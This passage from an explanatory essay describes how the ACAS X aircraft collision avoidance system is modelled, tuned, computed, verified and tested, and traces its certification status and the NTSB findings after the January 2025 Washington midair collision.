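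The system chooses from 16 actions. One is to issue no advisory (or announce "clear of conflict"), and the other 15 are advisories, each of which sets a range of permitted vertical rates. "Climb" means at least 1,500 feet per minute and "increase climb" at least 2,500, while "do not climb" allows any rate up to zero. The advisories and the limits on the order in which they can be issued come from TCAS, so pilots need little retraining.

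The intruder receives a random vertical acceleration each second, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. After 20 seconds, the intruder's altitude has a standard deviation of about 155 feet around the straight-line prediction. An error of that size can determine whether two aircraft have a near midair collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

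The pilot's delay is random too. After a first advisory, the pilot has a 1/6 chance of starting to respond each second, which gives an average delay of 5 seconds. The probability that the pilot still hasn't responded after 5 seconds is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)^5 = \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 0.40$$

In the book's model, pilots take an average of 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory, but there is a 16% chance that they still haven't responded after 10 seconds. TCAS, the existing collision avoidance system, assumes that every pilot responds after 5 seconds. A plan that works only if the pilot responds within that time is therefore safe under TCAS's assumptions but risky under the book's model. The average delay is also 5 seconds when an advisory reverses direction, but 3 seconds when it becomes stronger or weaker in the same direction. Once pilots in the model respond, they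 accelerate about as hard as TCAS assumes, with some random variation.

The model doesn't include pilots who deliberately do the opposite of what the system advises. Until a pilot responds, the aircraft drifts at random, as the intruder does. ACAS X can detect an aircraft going the wrong way, because it measures vertical rates every second, but its planning doesn't account for pilots doing this on purpose. Kochenderfer reports that researchers tried modeling pilots in more detail and giving intruders their own collision avoidance systems, but found little benefit. Simple models are also easier for designers to check and less likely to fit the quirks of one airspace.

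### Rewards, and whose preferences they carry

The reward table has 20 entries. These five show the scale:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| $\tau$ reaches zero with the aircraft within 175 feet vertically | −1 |
| Reversing an advisory | −0.008 |
| Strengthening an advisory | −0.005 |
| Weakening an advisory | −0.001 |
| No advisory, or "clear of conflict" | +0.000000001 |

If several events occur together, their rewards add up. Considered alone, the penalty for a reversal makes reversing worthwhile if it cuts the probability of a collision by more than 0.8 percentage points. The tiny positive reward encourages the system to end an advisory that is no longer useful.

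The first version penalized only near collisions, initial advisories, strengthenings and reversals. The designers added other terms when simulations showed behavior they didn't want. In one case described by Holland and colleagues, early versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive climb and descend advisories. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added another that grows with the gap between the pilot's current vertical rate and the advised one. Later versions replaced many of these advisories with milder ones.

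The rewards are therefore closer to control settings than to a statement of values. The designers chose them for the resulting behavior, which they judged with a separate utility function that combines measures such as collision risk and alert rate into one score. The reward of −0.008 for a reversal does not mean that the designers considered 125 reversals as bad as one collision.

Finding good settings is slow, because each candidate design needs millions of simulated encounters. Kochenderfer says this takes an hour per design on a cluster of 64 computers. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, a thesis from the same program, Lepird (2015) calculated that even at 25 minutes per design, a standard genetic algorithm with 100 designs per generation would take nearly three months to run 50 generations.

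The team reduced the computation needed for the search in two ways. They first varied each parameter on its own and dropped those that hardly affected performance. They then fitted a surrogate model, a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the remaining parameters, to the designs they had already simulated. They repeatedly used the surrogate to find the design with the largest expected improvement, simulated that design on the cluster, and updated the surrogate with the result. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (2013), Smith used this method to choose 80 designs to simulate for a version of ACAS X meant for approaches to parallel runways. Smith also repeated the search with different weights on safety and nuisance alerts.

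The quality of a search like this is limited by its weights. For the tuning that the book describes, an ad hoc committee of experts chose the weights by consensus. The book's third chapter teaches a formal way to elicit utilities, but Kochenderfer leaves formal elicitation for ACAS X to future work.

Lepird took up that work. The program showed five of the best designs to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a European air traffic research project, potential vendors and pilot associations, and asked which they preferred. An algorithm then inferred weights for 12 performance measures from the answers. One weight rose from 0.05 to 0.23, while another fell from 0.225 to 0.09. In a test with only two measures, near midair collisions and advisories, the weights moved from 0.99 and 0.01 to about 0.51 and 0.49. Each weight applies to performance relative to a target, so these figures don't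 mean that an advisory counts almost as much as a near midair collision.

ACAS X therefore reflects the preferences of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and the engineers who ran the process. Passengers bear most of the risk, but Lepird's list of those consulted includes no group that represents them directly. Lepird published the weights but withheld the names of the measures, to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial", so outsiders can't easily check the result. Explicit weights make it possible to debate a trade-off that is implicit in TCAS's rules, but only among people who know what the weights apply to.

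### Computing 26 million states in one sweep

With the model and rewards fixed, dynamic programming finds the value of every action in every state. Altitude and vertical rate are continuous, so the computer works on a grid:

| Variable | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±4,000 feet | 33 |
| Own vertical rate | ±10,000 feet per minute | 25 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±10,000 feet per minute | 25 |
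| Time to potential collision | 0 to 40 seconds | 41 |

The altitude and vertical-rate points are closer together near zero, where small differences matter most. Multiplying the four numbers gives 845,625 points. Each point has 31 combinations of advisory and response, because the pilot may or may not respond to each of the 15 advisories, and there is one more case with no advisory. This gives about 26.2 million states in total.

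A single sweep of value iteration is enough here because $\tau$ only falls, whereas the crying-baby problem needed many sweeps because the baby can return to the same state. The state at $\tau = 0$ determines whether the aircraft have collided. A state at $\tau = 1$ can lead only to states at $\tau = 0$, so the computer uses their known values to evaluate every action at $\tau = 1$. It then does the same for $\tau = 2$ and so on up to 40. At each step it replaces the continuous range of random accelerations with a few weighted values, and interpolates when the next state falls between grid points.

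The whole sweep takes a few minutes on a workstation. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes an earlier version that produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The table stores the value of every action, not just the best one, because the system needs all the values in flight.

The optimization can find strategies that its designers didn't expect. In a simplified example from the 2012 article, both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude. The best policy is to delay the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, because an immediate alert could be unnecessary or commit the pilot to the wrong direction. The article reports that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay. In another case, the aircraft is climbing and is slightly below the intruder.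 The best advisory can be to keep climbing through the intruder's altitude, because there isn't enough time to pass below.

### From the table to an advisory

In flight, ACAS X can't know exactly which state it is in. Transponders round altitude to the nearest 25 or 100 feet, and the remaining measurements are noisy. Each second the system updates a belief with three parts, which it treats as independent:

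- **Altitude and vertical rates.** A filter turns the measurements into a set of possible states, each with a weight.
- **The pilot's response.** Bayes' rule compares the aircraft's vertical rate with what the advisory would produce if the pilot were following it.
- **Time to potential collision.** A second table, also computed in advance, gives the probability that the aircraft will come close horizontally in 0, 1, 2 and up to 39 seconds. The remaining probability goes to 40 seconds or more.

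The designers computed the second table backward, one second at a time, starting from positions where the aircraft are already close. They could instead have simulated random paths during the flight, but that may be too slow, and a safety system that relies on random numbers is harder to certify.

The system then applies QMDP, averaging each action's stored value over the belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intruder has a 70% chance of passing safely and a 30% chance of not doing so. In the safe case, staying silent is worth −0.01 and "climb" −0.02. In the dangerous case, they are worth −0.40 and −0.05. The averages are −0.127 for staying silent and −0.029 for "climb", so the system advises a climb even though the intruder will probably pass safely.

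Before choosing an advisory, the system adjusts some values with costs that aren't in the table. The most important example is the ban on advisories at low altitude. Kuchar and Drumm report that TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground, to avoid disturbing pilots near landing and conflicting with terrain. The ACAS X designers wanted to keep the TCAS altitude rules, but height above ground isn't one of the table's six variables, and adding it would have multiplied the table's size. Instead, the software gives an advisory an infinite cost when a rule forbids it.

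Other online costs discourage restarting an advisory soon after it ends and block directions that conflict with the other aircraft's advisory. One penalizes continuing an advisory when the pilot isn't responding and both aircraft are moving vertically in the same direction, as they were at Überlingen. So ACAS X still contains handwritten rules, including one for the kind of encounter Kochenderfer uses to criticize TCAS. These rules make the plan suboptimal. For example, the table may give waiting a good score because a descent would still be possible in five seconds, even though the altitude rule will forbid it by then. Kochenderfer acknowledges the general problem but reports that the method worked well in experiments.

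The table covers only one intruder, because its size would grow exponentially with the number of intruders. With several intruders, the system looks up the action values for each and combines them. According to Katz and colleagues, it finds each action's lowest value across all the intruders, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. Avoiding one aircraft by a wide margin therefore can't compensate for a likely collision with another. If two intruders signal that they are moving in opposite directions, the system can also issue a special level-off advisory that is compatible with both.

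### What ACAS X plans and what it learns

For ACAS X, people specified the state variables, the form of the random accelerations, the pilot's response probabilities and the reward terms. Dynamic programming then computed the table from that model, without any examples of good advisories. In flight, the system updates its belief about the current encounter but doesn't change the table. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing center MGHPCC, describes the family as systems that "use machine learning to optimize traffic alerts", which is misleading about how ACAS X chooses its advisories.

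Learning from data is part of the design process. The surrogate model learns from simulation results which settings score well, and Lepird's algorithm learns weights from experts' choices. Researchers also used recorded radar data to build the air traffic model that generates many of the test encounters. Data affect the table indirectly, through the settings that people and search algorithms choose. In the book's terms, ACAS X puts planning inside optimization, because an outer search proposes settings and dynamic programming finds the best policy for each.

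Some related research uses neural networks to choose advisories. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies HCAS and VCAS, two open-source proofs of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. Both use neural networks to compress the large tables. Because a network only approximates the table, it can give a different advisory than the table would in some states, and a wrong advisory could send a pilot toward the other aircraft.

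## How ACAS X was tested and what became of it

Near midair collisions are too rare to count in test flights, so the developers of ACAS X had to estimate its safety mainly by simulation. The book's results are for an early prototype, and later versions differ, as do their reported figures.

### Estimating a rare risk

The simulations need encounters that resemble real traffic. The team found 393,077 encounters between aircraft in data that 130 US radars recorded between December 2007 and August 2008. They used the methods of the book's second chapter to learn two Bayesian networks from these encounters. One generates the start of an encounter, including the aircraft's vertical rates and how close they will pass. The other describes how their turn rates and vertical rates change from moment to moment. Together the two networks form the encounter model, which can produce any number of new encounters.

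Simulating these encounters with and without a collision avoidance system gives the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Most encounters are harmless, though, so a simple random sample would waste nearly all the computation. Kochenderfer describes the remedy, importance sampling, which deliberately generates too many dangerous encounters and gives each one less weight:

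$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of encounter $x_i$ under the encounter model, $q(x_i)$ is its probability under the distribution the simulation samples from, and $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the encounter ends in a near midair collision and 0 otherwise. As an invented example, suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous under the encounter model, but half of the simulated encounters are. Each dangerous encounter then has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. Even with this method, a precise estimate takes hundreds of thousands of simulations.

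The prototype's risk ratio was less than 40% of TCAS's. If TCAS prevented 90% of near midair collisions, for example, the prototype would prevent more than 96%. The estimate relies on standard models of altimeter error, surveillance and pilot response. The pilot response model is a weak point, because few pilots in the Boston monitoring responded as TCAS assumes.

The team replayed more than 100,000 encounters that an FAA program had recorded around 21 busy terminal areas to measure how often the system would disturb pilots. The prototype issued 30% fewer alerts than TCAS and 22% fewer reversals. In one replay, an aircraft is descending while another climbs toward it and then levels off. TCAS issues an alert to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, reverses it to a climb, and then weakens the climb to a level-off. ACAS X waits slightly longer and issues a single level-off, which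 the pilot was about to do anyway. The FAA program monitors TCAS advisories, so its recordings may leave out encounters in which only ACAS X would alert.

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported in 2026 that ACAS X cuts nuisance alerts by 65% and the risk of a midair collision by 20%. The prototype's reduction in alerts was smaller, and its reduction in collision risk was much larger. Later tuning may have given up some safety to avoid more alerts, but the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

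The first flight test took place in August 2013 at the FAA's technical center in Atlantic City. A Convair 580 carried the prototype on 11 flights totaling more than 21 hours, and its crew flew 127 scripted test cards against a King Air and another Convair. The hardware and software never failed. To fit the older hardware, the engineers had compressed the tables and limited the system to the four closest intruders.

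The flights also exposed problems. The prototype issued unwanted alerts in some encounters where the aircraft were leveling off 500 feet apart, and in normal approaches to parallel runways. It sometimes failed to issue a reversal when one was desirable, a known fault in the older version of the logic on board. Some results differed from the simulations, and the team changed the next round of analysis to account for this. Scripted encounters like these can show whether the equipment works and whether the simulations resemble real flight, but there were too few to confirm a risk ratio.

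### What the encounter model may miss

The main objection to the safety estimate is that it depends on the encounter model. If real traffic differs from the radar data, the true risk ratio could be much better or worse than the simulated one. Kochenderfer acknowledges this and notes that European encounters differ because air traffic control procedures are different there. A national average can also hide a dangerous local pattern, because encounters at a single airport make up a tiny share of the total.

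The developers first responded with stress testing. They simulated exhaustive variations of certain kinds of encounter, including unlikely ones, instead of sampling typical traffic. This can expose failures that a realistic sample would rarely contain, but it doesn't show how often those failures would happen.

Other researchers used probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of a bad outcome across all the paths in a simplified model. Because it doesn't rely on sampling, it can't miss a rare failure by chance, but the result still depends on the probabilities in the model.

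Theorem proving does not need those probabilities. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues calculated the positions and speeds from which following each advisory would keep the aircraft safely apart. They used a theorem prover to check that these safe regions were correct. Their basic model assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line and that the pilot follows the advisory with at least a certain acceleration.

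They then compared the safe regions with the advisories of a real ACAS X version and found some conflicts, where the system chose an advisory that the theorem didn't certify as safe. A conflict isn't always an error, because a later advisory may still prevent the collision, but it gives the designers a specific case to examine, which an average risk ratio doesn't. The proof covers only the safe regions under the stated assumptions, so it doesn't establish that ACAS X as a whole is safe.

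### Neural networks as a test case

An early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, used a table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers, including Kochenderfer, trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. The networks recommend turns instead of climbs and descents. Such approximations need to be checked at inputs between the points used in training.

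*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, introduced a method for doing so. Each network has 300 hidden units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. With two cases per unit, there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear constraints and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. The researchers proved, for example, that most of the networks never give "clear of conflict" when an intruder within a certain range is directly ahead and approaching. For another property, they found an input for which a network gave the wrong advice.

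The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard benchmark for verification tools, and leading tools can check most of the original properties in seconds. These properties concern a single decision, though, and avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed complete encounters and found some in which the networks' advice led to a collision, even with perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight. The result applies to networks based on an early prototype, but it shows that proofs about individual decisions aren't enough to rule out collisions.

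### Why fewer alerts can mean more safety

All these methods evaluate the advice, but a person has to follow it. The last chapter of Kochenderfer's book, by Hayley Davison Reynolds, distinguishes how much users trust a system from how much trust it deserves. Frequent false alarms can make users trust a system too little and neglect it, which the chapter calls disuse, while a long record of good performance can make them trust it too much and stop checking its advice. The alert rate therefore affects safety as well as convenience, because an unnecessary alert may make a pilot ignore a necessary one later.

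The Air Current cites FAA figures showing that 65% of pilots comply with TCAS climb advisories and 70% with descend advisories, with much lower rates near the ground. Nobody has definitively explained why pilots don't comply, although studies have linked fewer nuisance alerts to a greater willingness to respond. If ACAS X also makes pilots more willing to respond, its benefit could be larger than a simulation with fixed pilot behavior would suggest.

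Complacency is harder to design against. Davison Reynolds recommends giving users a good mental model of the system, regular feedback on its accuracy and, where time permits, the reasons for its advice. One of the chapter's examples is a green arc on a Boeing 767 display, which marks where the aircraft will reach a selected altitude if it continues in a straight line. A pilot can learn the arc's limits during a single approach. ACAS X is much harder to learn this way, because its advice comes from millions of stored values and the pilot has only seconds to act. Pilots therefore have to learn its limits mainly through training.

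ACAS X also issues traffic advisories, which warn of a nearby aircraft without telling the pilot to maneuver. Ideally, they come 10 to 15 seconds before a resolution advisory. ACAS X bases them on the table's value for giving no resolution advisory, which falls as a collision becomes more likely. It issues the warning when that value is low enough and the value of the best resolution advisory is nearly as high or higher. The warning lasts at least 8 seconds so that it doesn't flicker on and off.

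### A standard without a product

The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, took effect on 28 February 2020. In March 2022 the agency stopped accepting new applications under the TCAS standard. By September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for approval of an ACAS Xa unit, according to an FAA presentation by Maggard (2023), *Collision Avoidance Systems*. European rules still required TCAS version 7.1 at that time. The European regulator was working on a change to allow ACAS Xa.

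In spring 2026, The Air Current reported that the FAA still hadn't certified any commercial version of ACAS X. Airlines have little reason to hurry, because TCAS version 7.1 also meets the US operating rules, as Maggard notes. ACAS X also requires ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, and many airliners don't have it. Certification is also demanding, because the FAA classifies a missing or incorrect resolution advisory as a hazardous failure, one of its more serious categories.

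The FAA released standards for equipment using ACAS Xu, another version, on 2 March 2026. The industry standard for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, was still unfinished at that time. Xr can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and it has a low-altitude mode that treats the ground as another intruder.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land, and the helicopter was following a route that passed under the approach path. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Congress in her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that a helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane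 on that approach. Between 2018 and early 2025, airplanes and helicopters on this route and a connecting one came within 500 feet of each other 348 times.

The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory followed. TCAS suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. The crew had been trained not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system.

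The NTSB simulated what ACAS X would have done. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported these results:

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with current altitude limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near midair collision cut by more than 90% |
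| Developmental ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's TCAS limits unchanged | Risk of a near midair collision cut by more than 50% |

With its current limits, ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew an earlier warning but still no instruction to climb or descend, because the altitude rule would have overridden the table. Lowering the limit to 300 feet makes such a difference because the jet was still above that height when an advisory would have been useful.

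These simulations concern one accident and don't show how many unnecessary advisories a lower limit would cause elsewhere. The Air Current reported that experts at an NTSB hearing generally agreed that ACAS Xa may be better than TCAS at recognizing real threats at low altitude. But an aircraft close to the ground may be unable to climb or descend quickly enough, and crews who fly with both systems would have to learn different limits.

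The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits first and to require them only if they prove safe. It also recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS and, once the standard is ready, ACAS Xr on helicopters in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports. It further recommended that traffic advisories give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, instead of just "Traffic, traffic".

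Simpler equipment could also have helped. Homendy described a simulation in which an alerting system based on ADS-B In warned the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's position each time. With such a system, the pilots must still find the other aircraft and decide what to do. But ACAS X costs at least ten times as much as systems that only show traffic or warn of it, according to The Air Current.

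Congress has given priority to ADS-B In, a simpler technology than ACAS X. In December 2025, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which centers on an ADS-B In requirement, but the bill fell one vote short in the House in February 2026. The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April. On 7 December 2026, negotiators announced a compromise that would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already have to broadcast their positions. The compromise also directs the FAA to develop a plan for advancing ACAS X, according to Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026). Neither chamber had yet voted on it, but lawmakers expected to include it in a year-end package, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).
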